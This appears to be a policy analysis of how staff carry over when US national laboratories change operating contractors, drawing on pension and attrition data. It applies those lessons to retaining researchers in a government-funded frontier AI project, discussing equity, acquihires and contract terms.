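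Sandia had a surge of retirements in fiscal years 2011 and 2012, when Lockheed Martin still ran the laboratory. NNSA attributes the surge to announced changes in retiree benefits, which encouraged some people to leave early. Fewer people retired in the next two years, so many of those who left had probably just brought their retirement forward. The later change of operator, which left the pension alone, had no reported effect.

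The 2017 changeover wasn't a demanding test, though, because only 15.5 percent of the staff were eligible to retire in 2018. By 2016, Sandia had closed its pension to new employees and gave them a 401(k) instead, with an automatic contribution of 6 percent of salary on top of the usual match (Sandia Lab News, 2016). Many employees therefore had no traditional pension.

### Los Alamos, 2018

Los Alamos is harder to square with the pension explanation, because departures rose there even though the plan continued.

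Los Alamos National Security (LANS), which had taken over in 2006, lost the contract after a series of safety and security lapses. Triad National Security replaced it. Triad was formed by Battelle, the Texas A&M University System and the University of California, which had also been a parent of LANS. The transition ran from early July to the end of October. NNSA extended the old contract to allow the full four months, partly to provide stability for the workforce (NNSA 2019).

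Triad sent out 10,200 job offers in September. According to the minutes of the Regents of the University of California's *National Laboratories Subcommittee* (2018), Triad's incoming director, Thomas Mason, said that staff had the usual right of first refusal and that most would keep the same job and salary, and largely the same benefits. The TCP1 pension got a new sponsor, and its name changed from the LANS Defined Benefit Pension Plan, as it appears in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Benefits Plan Reports & Notices*, to the Triad Defined Benefit Pension Plan.

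The incoming director told the regents that some staff had taken the opportunity to retire but that attrition did not look significant. According to *Triad Still on Track to Take Over Los Alamos on Nov. 1* (Leone, 2018), some managers from LANS's parent companies were also returning to them.

Later accounts describe a bigger effect. *LANL Regular Employee Population and Demographics, FY15-21* (Daly, Moore and colleagues, 2022) reports a "large spike" in departures in fiscal year 2018 and links it to the changeover. NNSA reported a noticeable increase in retirements and other voluntary departures as the takeover approached. The director had spoken five weeks before the takeover, using preliminary data on job offers, which would not have been sent to people who had retired earlier in the year.

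The size of the spike can only be estimated roughly. Los Alamos lost 1,308 regular employees in fiscal years 2017 and 2018 combined, more than half of them to retirement. The incoming director put normal turnover at about 500 a year. If 2017 was a normal year, about 800 people left in 2018. Of those, 123 went to N3B, a separate contractor to which the Department of Energy had moved the site's cleanup work. Without them, the total is about 685, which exceeds normal turnover by about 185 people, or a little over 2 percent of the 7,876 regular employees. The count stops on September 30, so it misses anyone who left in the last month before the takeover.

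Some of the extra retirements would have happened under any operator. About 44 percent of regular employees were eligible to retire, and retirements had been rising slowly since fiscal year 2013. But an aging workforce doesn't explain why more of the people who weren't about to retire also left. Some of them may have disliked the new management or seen the changeover as a natural time to leave. Neither NNSA nor the laboratory published exit interviews that could establish their reasons.

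The chance to draw a pension while keeping the same job, an incentive in 2006, was largely missing. The TCP1 plan and its members both moved to the new employer, so members presumably had to stop work to collect from it. Staff who had chosen TCP2 in 2006 could already draw their university pensions while working, whoever held the contract.

### Pantex, 2024

Pantex, near Amarillo, Texas, assembles and takes apart nuclear weapons. Until 2024, Consolidated Nuclear Security (CNS) ran both Pantex and the Y-12 plant under one contract. NNSA (2024) announced in June that PanTeXas Deterrence would take over Pantex, and CNS kept Y-12.

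Under NNSA's usual terms, the new company had to offer jobs to all the staff it deemed necessary, except a handful of top managers, with the same pay for the same job. It also had to become the sponsor of the existing benefit plans. NNSA allowed four months for the transition, which began in mid-July, and extended the Pantex part of the old contract past its September 30 end date to cover that period. The new company took over on November 1, according to Pantex (2024).

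Separating the two sites meant sorting people, policies and money:

- **People.** Besides limiting the hiring preference to those who worked mainly for Pantex, NNSA required the new company to plan retirement and health benefits for staff who had transferred from Y-12 and were not in the Pantex benefit plans.
- **Policies.** The personnel rules approved under the shared contract stayed in force at Pantex until NNSA approved new ones.
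- **Pension money.** Pantex staff had their own pension plans, but CNS invested some of the plans' money in a pooled trust that also held money for other CNS plans.

According to the Department of Labor's *Form 5500 Annual Return/Report of Employee Benefit Plan* (2024), PanTeXas Deterrence replaced CNS on November 1 as sponsor of the pension plan for members of the plant's Metal Trades Council, a group of unions. The plan moved from the CNS trust to a new Pantex trust in December. This was much simpler than dividing the University of California's plan, because CNS had pooled only the plans' investments and its accounts already recorded each plan's share.

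The plan's assets fell from $234.4 million to $222.6 million during 2024. The plan paid $15.0 million in benefits and $2.2 million in expenses and lost $3.2 million on its investments, while the employer contributed $8.7 million. These amounts account for the whole drop, so the changeover didn't cause it.

The filing also shows that the number of active members fell from 524 to 485, or by 7.4 percent. Attrition across the whole plant was 5 to 6 percent a year in 2018, and lower among craft workers and technicians. The plan's rate may be higher partly because it has been closed to new members since 2016, so its membership gets older every year and nobody can join to replace those who leave. Benefit payments were 15 percent higher than in 2023, which would fit a rise in retirements. The filing doesn't give the reasons for departures or the months they occurred, and it leaves out most of the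 plant's employees.

Pantex had 3,266 employees in September 2018, about 28 percent of them eligible to retire. At the attrition rate then, 160 to 200 people would leave in an ordinary year, more than half of them retirees. Neither NNSA nor the plant appears to have released a comparable figure for 2024, which would show whether the changeover made a difference.

### Fermilab, 2025

Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago, changed operators on January 1, 2025, after a 90-day transition. About 2,100 staff moved to the new company, Fermi Forward Discovery Group. The University of Chicago and Universities Research Association, a consortium, made up the old operator and also lead the new one. Two industrial firms, Amentum and Longenecker & Associates, joined them, according to Physics World's *US Department of Energy announces new Fermilab contractor*.

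The public announcements did not cover the retirement plans or their sponsor. The department's 2017 pay clause was still standard at the time, so Fermilab's staff probably had similar protection for their pensions and base pay. No count of accepted offers, retirements or resignations around the changeover seems to be public.

The best-known departure was that of the director, Lia Merminga, who resigned days after the takeover. The physicist Young-Kee Kim, a former deputy director, became interim director. WTTW News' *Fermilab Director Resigns Following Announcement of New Management Contractor* reports that a spokesperson would not confirm whether Merminga had been forced out. The new operator's board chair credited her with a significant role in winning the contract, so the new company was not simply removing its predecessor's manager. Laboratory directors usually fall outside the hiring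 preference, and one director's resignation does not show what other staff did.

Fermilab's troubles had also begun well before the changeover. The department gave its operations low marks in 2021, and major projects ran late and over budget. In July 2024 a group of staff whistleblowers called the laboratory "doomed" without new management. The next month the laboratory cut back operations to reduce a budget shortfall and made employees take vacation. The department announced the new operator in October.

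An employee who left in early 2025 could have been reacting to any of this. The whistleblowers complained that the new operator was too much like the old one, so some people may have left because too little had changed. A count of departures alone could not separate these motives. It would help to know how many people resigned between August and October 2024, before they knew who would run the laboratory.

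### How far the cases support the pension explanation

| | Sandia | Los Alamos | Pantex | Fermilab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | May 2017 | November 2018 | November 2024 | January 2025 |
| Staff | 11,471 (2018) | 7,876 regular staff; 10,200 job offers | 3,266 (2018) | About 2,100 |
| Transition | Just over 3 months | 4 months | About 3½ months | 90 days |
| Pension sponsor afterward | NTESS | Triad | PanTeXas Deterrence | Not stated in the announcements |
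| Eligible to retire, 2018 | 15.5% | 44% | 28% | No figure found |
| Effect on departures | None reported | Noticeable rise | No sitewide count | No count |

Sandia's record fits the prediction well, but Los Alamos's rules out the strictest version, that departures stay entirely normal if the pension continues. Breaking up a pension may still make the rise in departures much larger. At Livermore in 2007, about 540 more people than usual retired in three months, or roughly 7 percent of active plan members. The estimated excess at Los Alamos in 2018 was a little over 2 percent across a whole year, including people who left for other jobs.

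However, these percentages measure different things. Many of Livermore's retirees seem to have kept working there, whereas Los Alamos's 2018 figure counts people who left. Los Alamos may therefore have lost more experienced workers in its quieter changeover than Livermore did. The evidence that splitting a pension leads people to start collecting it is stronger than the evidence that it leads them to leave the laboratory.

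Differences in age also make the workforces hard to compare fairly. Los Alamos had nearly three times Sandia's share of staff eligible to retire, so the same level of anxiety would have produced more retirements there. Los Alamos counts everyone aged 50 or over as eligible, while Pantex employees become eligible at 55. The economy affects departures too. At Pantex, retirements slowed after the 2008 downturn and total attrition rose during an oil and gas boom, both under the usual pension arrangements.

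Keeping some of the same parent organizations doesn't explain the pattern. Los Alamos kept the University of California and still had a spike. Sandia's parent changed completely, from Lockheed Martin to Honeywell, and the lab reported no spike.

A better test would use monthly counts of retirements and resignations, by age and pension plan, for a couple of years before and after each takeover. The Savannah River Site, whose next operator will have similar pension terms, could provide such a test. In 2018, planners at the site's tritium operation, which supplies a radioactive gas used in nuclear weapons, expected a change of contractor to increase retirements.

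## Why most laboratory staff stay when their employer changes

Most staff stayed even in the changeovers with the most reported departures. At Livermore in 2007 more than 99 percent accepted their job offers, and the extra departures at Los Alamos in 2018 came to a little over 2 percent of regular employees. An argument with five premises explains this workforce carryover, the passage of a site's staff from one operator to the next:

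1. The facilities, materials and funded work stay with the government.
2. The outgoing contractor usually has no comparable work to offer.
3. The successor contractor must offer most staff the same job at similar pay.
4. Employees keep the benefits they have already earned.
5. Their skills, security clearances and family ties are worth most near the site.

If all five premises are true, employees lose very little by staying, whereas they would have to give up their work to leave and would get nothing from the old employer in return. Most are therefore better off staying. They are still free to leave, and an employee for whom one of the premises is false has more reason to do so.

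Only the job offer and the benefit protection are contract terms, and whether pay stays similar now depends on the individual contract. The other reasons staff stay are tied to the site, such as a reactor that exists nowhere else or family living nearby. A government could put the same promises about jobs and pensions into a contract with an AI company, but it could not create these ties to a site by contract.

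### Staff follow the work

Some laboratory work can be done in only one place, so staff who leave have to give it up. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (July 2026) lists three facilities with one-of-a-kind capabilities: Livermore's National Ignition Facility (a giant fusion laser) and Sandia's Z Pulsed Power Facility and Annular Core Research Reactor.

When an operating contract changes hands, the funding for the work also stays with the site and goes to the new contractor. NNSA spends more than $20 billion a year through nine such contracts, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* of September 2026.

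Moving part of the work to another company is a harder test of whether the work is what keeps staff. In 2018, 123 Los Alamos employees changed employers to follow the cleanup work to N3B, as we would expect if it is.

### When the old employer has other jobs

Most operators are single-purpose companies with no other work to offer staff, but the University of California still had campuses with physics and engineering departments after it stopped running Los Alamos and Livermore directly. In January 2006 its regents were to consider a pension rule that the university said would remove "a significant barrier" to moving between the university and the new Los Alamos company.

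Few people seem to have left for the campuses at the changeover. At Livermore, deaths, transfers and record corrections together reduced the pension plan's active membership by only 18 in the summer of 2007. That is a net figure, so there could have been more moves than it shows, but probably not hundreds. Campuses hire for teaching and research, so they might have had room for a few physicists, but they had no use for thousands of weapons designers, machinists and guards. The university was also a partner in both new companies, so it had its own reasons to want the staff to stay at the laboratories.

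Some industrial parent companies have jobs to offer elsewhere in the weapons complex. In 2024, Honeywell was the sole parent company of the operators of both Sandia and the Kansas City plant in Missouri, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024). If it lost Sandia, it could offer some engineers jobs in Kansas City, but they would have to move to another state. There couldn't be many such jobs, since the plant had about 6,400 employees in 2022 and Sandia had about 14,200.

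### Managers on loan and jobs that don't last

This reasoning mostly doesn't apply to executives on loan from a parent company. The successor doesn't have to keep them, and the parent company has other work for them, as it did for some Los Alamos managers in 2018.

When an operator's parent companies change, the site can also lose access to their experts. In fiscal year 2025, Livermore's operator used experts from its parent companies to help with problems as they arose and to staff reviews in areas such as quality assurance and risk management, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). A new operator would have to get that help from its own parent companies.

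For everyone else, the weak point of the job offer is that the job may not last. According to the Associated Press, attrition and layoffs cut Livermore's workforce of 8,000 by about 1,800 in the two and a half years up to May 2008, a period that included the changeover. The 440 people laid off that month included about 60 engineers, 30 physicists and 15 chemists. An employee who expected these cuts could reasonably have turned down the offer and looked for a more secure job.

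The prospects at the weapons sites look much better now. GAO reported in July 2026 that the sites' contractors estimated needing an extra $1.2 billion a year over 20 years for science and engineering staff. That was more than NNSA had expected to spend on all the extra staff, programs and facilities in its plan. NNSA officials considered the estimates unreliable, and GAO found that the laboratories had interpreted the request differently. NNSA now plans a full analysis by December 2027.

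Even a much smaller increase would give a new contractor good reason to keep the existing staff. The director of Los Alamos expected stable budgets and some further hiring in fiscal year 2026, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Mason covers pits, traffic, environment and more during year-end Public Town Hall* (2025).

### People who can already retire

Protecting earned benefits affects people differently depending on their age. A 45-year-old whose pension continues under the new contractor has a reason to stay and let it grow, while a 60-year-old with the same protection can already afford to leave and live on the pension.

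The retirement waves are therefore consistent with the argument. If it is right, people who are eligible to retire should leave more often than their colleagues, and Los Alamos had expected many retirements anyway. Moss (2016), in *Los Alamos National Laboratory looks to replace retiring employees*, reported that laboratory officials foresaw a "mass exodus" of experienced staff over the next five years. The 2018 changeover came in the middle of that period, so some of the people who retired that year had probably already been planning to.

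The next changeovers will involve younger workforces. Much of the Los Alamos workforce retired in the decade before July 2025 (Mencinger, 2025, *Los Alamos National Laboratory says it's planning another hiring blitz in FY2026*). About 70 percent of Livermore's 8,800 staff have worked there for ten years or less.

Newer staff at the weapons sites generally have only a 401(k), so retirement waves should be smaller, but pensions will also do less to keep people. How many stay when the contractor changes will depend more on the work itself and on whether people want to live near the site.

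### Livermore and Silicon Valley

An engineer who leaves Los Alamos for a technology company will often have to move. A Livermore engineer may be able to take a job in Silicon Valley without moving, so family ties to the area are a much weaker reason to stay at the laboratory.

Computing staff can earn far more outside the laboratories. According to a 2020 Department of Energy report quoted in the National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023), large internet companies regularly paid strong new computer science graduates more than $300,000 a year in salary, bonus and stock, and a principal engineer could get seven figures. The department described this as many times what the same people could earn at its laboratories, and named AI and machine learning among the sources of demand. One weapons contractor told GAO that it could compete on base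 salary but not on bonuses and stock options.

Computing skills are also easy to take elsewhere, and someone who trains machine learning models has many possible employers. Much weapons work, by contrast, requires hands-on experience that people can get only inside the nuclear complex, and a warhead specialist probably has few other places to use it. The security clearance required for weapons work may still help its holder get a job with another defense employer, because its requirements are similar to those for a Top Secret clearance.

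Technology companies are hiring whether or not the laboratory changes operators, and the pay they offer draws some staff away every year. A changeover adds to these departures only if it makes the laboratory a worse place to work or prompts people to reconsider jobs they would otherwise have kept. Livermore's pension records for the summer of 2007 show no rush to other employers.

Competition for staff also varies with the economy. In early 2024, Livermore's director, Kim Budil, said the laboratory was "in quite a good place" on recruitment and retention (Ambrose, 2024, *Nuclear Security Lab Directors Spotlight Workforce and Infrastructure Needs*). She credited a better pay and benefits package, and said that a downturn in the technology industry had reduced competition.

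### How many people leave in an ordinary year

Annual attrition at the weapons sites ranged from 5.3 percent to over 12 percent between fiscal years 2018 and 2023, according to GAO's 2024 report. It rose in 2021 and 2022, when record numbers of Americans were quitting their jobs, and fell back to around 8 percent in 2023. Federal agencies had similar rates. Retirements made up between a quarter and just over half of the departures, depending on the site.

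These rates are a useful baseline for a changeover. At 8 percent a year, a site with Livermore's 8,800 staff would lose

8,800 × 0.08 × 4/12 = about 235 people

during a four-month transition, even if nobody minded the new operator.

According to the same GAO report, outside candidates accepted between 80 and 93 percent of these contractors' job offers from fiscal year 2018 to 2022. Among Livermore's own staff, 99 percent accepted in 2007. The comparison is rough because outside candidates often have several offers, but it fits the idea that a job is worth more to someone who already lives nearby and knows the work.

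The reasons people give for leaving, or for not coming, have little to do with who holds the contract. Contractors told GAO about pay, remote or expensive locations, and classified work that people can't do from home. Ambrose reports that James Peery, Sandia's director, said in 2024 that a disproportionate number of staff were leaving after three to seven years. Peery cited schools, crime and health care in Albuquerque, and housing costs at Sandia's California site. At Los Alamos the problem was a housing shortage. The laboratory used to recruit largely from coastal universities, but Mencinger reports that those recruits weren't always happy in northern New Mexico.

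Departures after only a few years hurt a laboratory because new staff take a long time to become useful. In Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2024), Los Alamos director Thomas Mason said that "the last thing we want" was for people to get through the hiring process, start to become proficient and then leave.

Most of this evidence comes from contractors and laboratory directors, who would benefit from more freedom to set pay. The contractors use exit surveys to ask employees why they are leaving, but NNSA wasn't collecting the results in 2024. NNSA agreed with GAO's recommendation to review what information it needed.

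Retention remains a concern in 2026. The Stimson Center's *Securing the Future* (2026) calls recruitment and retention "enduring" challenges for the nuclear security workforce. NNSA aims to make its sites "desirable employers" for top technical talent by the end of 2028, according to its head, Williams (2026).

### Does carryover preserve a site's problems?

If a laboratory has had years of accidents or cost overruns, keeping almost all of its staff could preserve the habits that caused them. This seems to have happened at Los Alamos, where safety lapses continued after Triad took over with most of the same workforce. In 2021 a pair of gloves for handling plutonium broke for the third time, contaminating three workers, and the laboratory had its second accidental flood. Press Enterprise's *Understaffed nuke agency hit by DOGE and safety worries* (2025) describes these as part of a "plague"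 of safety incidents.

A change of operator is usually explained as a way to replace the management, which is why the hiring preference for existing staff excludes senior managers. Other staff keep the same jobs under managers who are expected to set different priorities and enforce the rules better.

The Los Alamos incidents are better evidence that new management can take years to fix a site than that the old staff were the problem. NNSA's investigators found that a common factor in the incidents was the contractor's lack of "sufficient staff". The workers who carried over didn't cause that shortage, which was a failure of management or budgeting. A successor that had refused to hire many of them would have made it worse, because their replacements would have needed clearances and training before they could handle plutonium.

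The objection is more convincing for middle managers. Even under NNSA's broader exception, a supervisor three levels below the director has the right of first refusal on the same job. If that supervisor has been letting people skip safety checks, the new director has to discover this and then retrain or dismiss the supervisor, which takes time. The reply is also weaker when some of the parent organizations stay. The University of California has been part of every operator Los Alamos has had, so changes there have never brought in an entirely new group of owners.

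Some problems would remain under a new contractor, which would still need NNSA's approval for changes such as better pay or benefits. In 2024, three of the six contractors in GAO's study complained about how long approval took, and one said it could take three to six months. NNSA aimed for 60 days but didn't formally track its review times.

It would also inherit the same aging buildings. Sandia makes radiation-hardened chips for nuclear weapons in a facility that Peery said in 2024 was in "real decay" and "we're running it to failure". NNSA asked for money in fiscal year 2026 to add cleanroom space, but Congress didn't provide it, so the project can't go ahead until fiscal year 2027 at the earliest, whoever runs the laboratory.

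## Why an AI company's staff could leave with it

Suppose the US government or an international body hires a frontier AI company to build advanced models for a public project, and five years later gives the contract to another company. Most of the researchers might keep working for the company that lost the contract, whereas at a national laboratory nearly everyone would stay at the site and work for the new contractor.

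No government seems to have replaced a frontier AI company in this way, so the evidence has to come from other events.

The project could lose its researchers in two ways. The company might withdraw and keep them because it has other work for them, or the researchers might leave the company for another employer, such as a rival or their own startup, perhaps with years of the contract still to run. A clause that helps staff move from the outgoing company to its successor is useful if the company withdraws, but it doesn't stop a rival from hiring them.

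### The reasons for staying, applied to an AI company

The work, the job, the benefits and the location all give staff less reason to stay at an AI company than at a national laboratory.

Unlike a laboratory operator, an AI company normally owns its models and the code that trains them, though it often rents the computers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a deal with SpaceX for more than 220,000 AI chips at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026). Unless the project's contract provided otherwise, a company that left would take its models, code and computer leases with it, so researchers who wanted to continue the same work would have to go too.

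The company would also have jobs for them. Anthropic, for example, had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It could move 500 researchers to commercial work the day after a government contract ended, and would probably want them back.

A successor could still offer everyone the same job at the same salary, but salary may be the smaller part of a researcher's pay. AI companies also pay in shares that vest, meaning employees come to own them in stages as long as they stay. Someone who leaves keeps the vested shares and normally loses the rest, so changing employers can cost a researcher millions of dollars even at the same salary.

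Finally, several leading AI companies have offices in or near San Francisco, so a researcher can often join a rival without moving house. Fridman (2026) points out in *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* that few researchers have experience with the most advanced systems. Those who do can expect other offers.

### The OpenAI letter

OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday, November 17, 2023. By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees (97 percent) had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated Altman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

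OpenAI's employees could leave because other companies wanted to hire them. According to their letter, quoted in SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis*, Microsoft had promised "positions for all OpenAI employees" at a new subsidiary. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) reported that Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, was also trying to recruit them. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the letter even though he had sat on the board that dismissed Altman.

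Altman returned within days and the mass move never happened, so nobody knows how many of the 747 signers would have left. Signing carried little risk, and it must have been awkward to refuse once most colleagues had signed. But the letter is still good evidence about loyalty, because the staff sided with their chief executive and one another even though the board had the legal authority.

A laboratory's new operator can usually replace the senior managers without losing the physicists. If an AI project's new operator replaced the senior managers, their staff might follow them to a third employer.

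### Hiring the team and licensing the technology

Starting in 2024, large technology companies repeatedly hired a startup's leaders and some or all of its staff, then paid the startup to license its technology. Lawyers call this a reverse acquihire. No company formally buys another, so the parties have acted as if they didn't need to notify the government of a merger.

| Date | Startup | New employer | Who moved | Payment |
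|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Inflection | Microsoft | Nearly all of about 70 staff | $650 million |
| June 2024 | Adept | Amazon | Founders and nearly two-thirds of staff | Undisclosed |
| August 2024 | Character.AI | Google | Founders and 30 employees | $2.7 billion |
| August 2024 | Covariant | Amazon | Founders and about a quarter of staff | $380 million |
| June 2025 | Scale AI | Meta | Chief executive and some top technical staff | About $14 billion, for a 49% stake |
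| July 2025 | Windsurf | Google | Two co-founders and members of the research team | $2.4 billion |
| December 2025 | Groq | Nvidia | About 90% of staff | About $20 billion |

Fridman describes the first six deals, and Axios' *Scoop* (2025) describes the last. The share of staff who moved varies so much partly because the new employer chose whom to invite. The table therefore can't show how many people would have followed their leaders if everyone had received an offer. The Inflection deal comes closest to showing this, since Microsoft hired nearly all of the company's staff.

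The startups also agreed to these deals. Microsoft's payment to Inflection included $30 million for an agreement not to sue. A company that had just lost a government contract might not want to cooperate, so the deals are better evidence about staff leaving for a third employer than about a company that withdraws and keeps its staff.

The startup can be in poor shape afterward. Inflection appointed new leaders and turned to selling its technology to businesses. Within weeks of its deal, Scale AI cut 200 employees and ended work with 500 contractors, according to a February letter to antitrust officials from US senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026). Google, Scale AI's largest customer, cut ties with it. If this happened to the company running a public AI project, it would still hold the contract but might no longer have the people to carry it out.

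Antitrust law might give the government some warning of a mass move. The Hart–Scott–Rodino Act requires companies to report large acquisitions in advance and wait, usually up to 30 days. Fridman argues that regulators should apply it to reverse acquihires because the buyer acquires the startup's know-how. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission said in January 2026 that the agency would look into such deals. But a reporting rule wouldn't cover researchers who resign one at a time, and it would delay a mass move but not necessarily stop it.

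Companies were still considering these deals in late 2026. In October, Nvidia was in early talks that could bring it the staff and technology of Reflection AI, a startup in which it already had an $800 million stake, according to *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (Constantin, 2026).

### Non-compete agreements in California

Employers in some states use non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to work for a competitor for some time after they leave. Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code makes most of these agreements void. The main exceptions are for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. Since January 2024, state law has also declared the banned agreements unenforceable wherever the employee signed them.

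Companies can still sue over stolen trade secrets. A researcher may take general skill and experience to a rival, but not the training code.

The ban helps a public project because the outgoing company couldn't use a non-compete to keep its researchers from joining the successor. But the successor also couldn't use one to stop them from leaving for a rival a month later.

### What Anthropic's flotation did for its staff

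Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026. The shares were priced at $83 and closed that day at $97.17, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

Employees held about 1.8 billion options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, in this case $2.91 on average. They also had more than 1.1 billion other share awards, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. At the offering price, these were worth about

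1.8 billion × ($83 − $2.91) + 1.1 billion × $83 = $235 billion.

Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, gives a similar total of $232 billion for roughly 5,300 employees. That averages almost $44 million each, but early employees have far more than the rest. Cameron reports an outside estimate that about 600 employees hold over $100 million each and up to 2,800 hold over $10 million.

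Cameron doesn't separate the total into vested and unvested shares, which matters because only unvested shares would tie a researcher to Anthropic if the company ran a public project and then lost that project.

Staff can't sell all their shares at once. Up to 315 million shares held by employees and other insiders became eligible for sale on the first day, and the rest follow in stages over roughly the next year, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). These limits delay sales but don't normally require shareholders to keep working for the company.

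As more shares vest and become easy to sell, some researchers, possibly as young as 30, will be in a similar financial position to a 60-year-old at Los Alamos with a full pension. They can afford to retire, start a company or take a lower-paid job that interests them more. A public project might even benefit from this if it offered work that interested them.

Famous researchers can also start the third employer themselves. Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop with other former senior Google staff. It raised $1.2 billion in its first funding round and hired 43 people, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*.

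Shares are less reliable than a pension for keeping staff, because their value can change quickly. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.30 on their second day of trading, 9 percent below the first day's close. Unvested shares could become a poor reason to stay if the price fell for a long time, or almost impossible for another employer to replace if it kept rising.

### Why a hiring preference does little here

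Researchers at an AI company have little need for a guaranteed job offer, because their old employer wants to keep them and its rivals want to hire them.

A hypothetical researcher on a public project earns a salary of $400,000 and has $10 million in unvested shares, a quarter of which vest each year. When her company loses the contract, the hiring preference requires the successor to offer her the same job at the same salary. If she accepts the offer, she gives up $2.5 million a year in shares. She keeps the shares if she does nothing, and her employer finds her other work.

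The successor would have offered the employee a job even without a hiring preference in the contract, since it needs people who know the project. The preference only guarantees her an offer, and she already had plenty. To change her decision, the contract would have to make the successor's job more attractive to her or her job at the outgoing company less attractive.

The preference would be more useful to the guards, technicians and administrators the company had hired for the project's data center, because it might have no other work for them. They would be in much the same position as most employees at Livermore or Pantex, and would have good reason to want the same protection.

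### The cost of keeping a pension and the cost of replacing shares

Take 500 researchers at an invented laboratory. Each earns $150,000, has 12 years of service in a 2 percent pension plan, and will work for ten more years with 3 percent raises. The final salary will be about $201,600. If the plan continues, each researcher's pension will be

0.02 × 22 × $201,600 = about $88,700 a year.

If the plan stopped at the changeover and nothing replaced it, each would get

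0.02 × 12 × $150,000 = $36,000 a year.

Keeping the plan adds about $52,700 a year to each pension. Assume that every $1 of yearly pension takes $14 to fund at retirement and that money invested today earns 5 percent a year. The cost today is then

14 × $52,700 ÷ 1.05¹⁰ = about $453,000

per researcher. Most of this is for the ten years of work still to come. If the successor instead started an identical plan from zero, the staff would lose only the effect of later raises on their first 12 years of service. Preserving that would cost about $106,000 each.

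Suppose 500 AI researchers each have $10 million in unvested shares. That $10 million is less than a quarter of the average total holding at Anthropic, though the real unvested amount could be higher or lower.

| | Per researcher | For 500 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving the effect of later raises on past service | $106,000 | $53 million |
| Continuing the whole pension for ten years | $453,000 | $226 million |
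| Replacing unvested shares | $10 million | $5 billion |

The shares cost about 22 times as much as continuing the whole pension. Even at $1 million a person, they would cost more than twice as much as the pension. The $5 billion for these 500 people is over five times what all Department of Energy contractors paid into their pension plans in fiscal year 2025.

The government's bill would also be hard to predict, because it would depend on the outgoing company's share price. If the shares rose by half before the changeover, a $5 billion bill would become $7.5 billion.

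Private buyers do compensate staff for their equity. When Nvidia hired most of Groq's staff, it arranged cash for their vested shares and replaced the unvested ones with Nvidia stock that vests over time, according to Axios. The deal valued Groq at $20 billion, almost three times its valuation a few months earlier. About 50 of those who moved received their whole packages in cash right away, which rewarded them for moving but gave them less reason to stay.

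Nvidia could use its own stock, but a government has no stock, so it would have to pay cash or choose a successor with valuable shares. Under the laboratories' cost-reimbursement system, that successor would presumably bill the government.

### What a better contract could do

The simplest idea to borrow from the laboratories is a separate, single-purpose company that employs the project's researchers. The international satellite organization Intelsat is a partial precedent. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, COMSAT, a private company that the US government had established, managed Intelsat for its first 15 years.

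Employing the staff through a separate company would make it harder for the contractor to withdraw with them, but the parent company could hire them back. Unlike the University of California after it gave up the weapons laboratories, an AI company could use almost everyone who had worked on the project's models.

A contract term forbidding the parent to rehire staff would be a bad solution. Agreements between employers not to hire certain people can break antitrust law, and California courts might refuse to enforce this one. A researcher who couldn't return to the parent could also go to a third employer, so the project would still lose her.

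Government ownership of the largest computers and the project's newest models would do more to keep researchers from leaving, because those who left would lose access to them. Researchers care about the machines they can use. Fridman notes that Meta reportedly offered recruits a set number of AI chips for their research.

Besides owning the new models, the government would need the right to keep using, after the contract ended, the code and training methods that the company had brought to the project. It would also need the right to let a successor use them, since the successor might be unable to continue the work otherwise. The government should secure these rights at the start, when several companies are competing for the contract and it can still choose another one.

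The contract could require the outgoing company to let employees' unvested shares keep vesting while they work for the successor. This would cost the government less than buying out the shares, because the company has already promised them, although bidders would probably ask for a higher fee in return. It would also leave the project's researchers owning shares in a company that might be competing with the project.

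The government could avoid that conflict with a project award, paid in cash to people who stay on the project for a set time, whoever runs it. Each new operator would take over the obligation to pay it, much as a laboratory's new operator takes over its pension plan. At $2 million a year for each of 500 researchers, the award would cost $1 billion a year, a large sum but one the government would know in advance. Unlike a hiring preference, it would also give staff a reason to turn down offers from a third employer.

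None of these terms would have much effect if the research leaders left and the other researchers wanted to follow them. The OpenAI letter suggests that a successor should think hard before replacing those leaders, and might want to offer them jobs before anyone else.

### Proposals for public AI projects

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), one of the more concrete proposals, calls for a group of countries to hire one or more companies to build AGI. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes. The project would own the resulting models and could pay for training runs three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

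The choice of company would need a two-thirds majority, so the United States couldn't replace it alone. The draft treaty has no terms covering the staff if the countries replaced the company.

Another part of the proposal might keep staff at the project anyway. Member countries would ban the largest training runs outside the project unless the project approved them, and other countries would lose access to AI trade if they didn't stop such training too. The outgoing company could still sell products and train smaller models. But researchers who wanted to work on the most advanced systems would have few places to do so outside the project, whether at the outgoing company or a rival, much like a physicist who needs Livermore's giant laser.

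Supporters of a single project see the monopoly mainly as a safety measure, because a developer with no close competitors could slow down at dangerous moments and more easily protect the models from theft. Forethought also suggests that sharing control among countries would help recruit top researchers who are reluctant to work for one government. That is plausible, but Forethought gives no evidence of how many would join.

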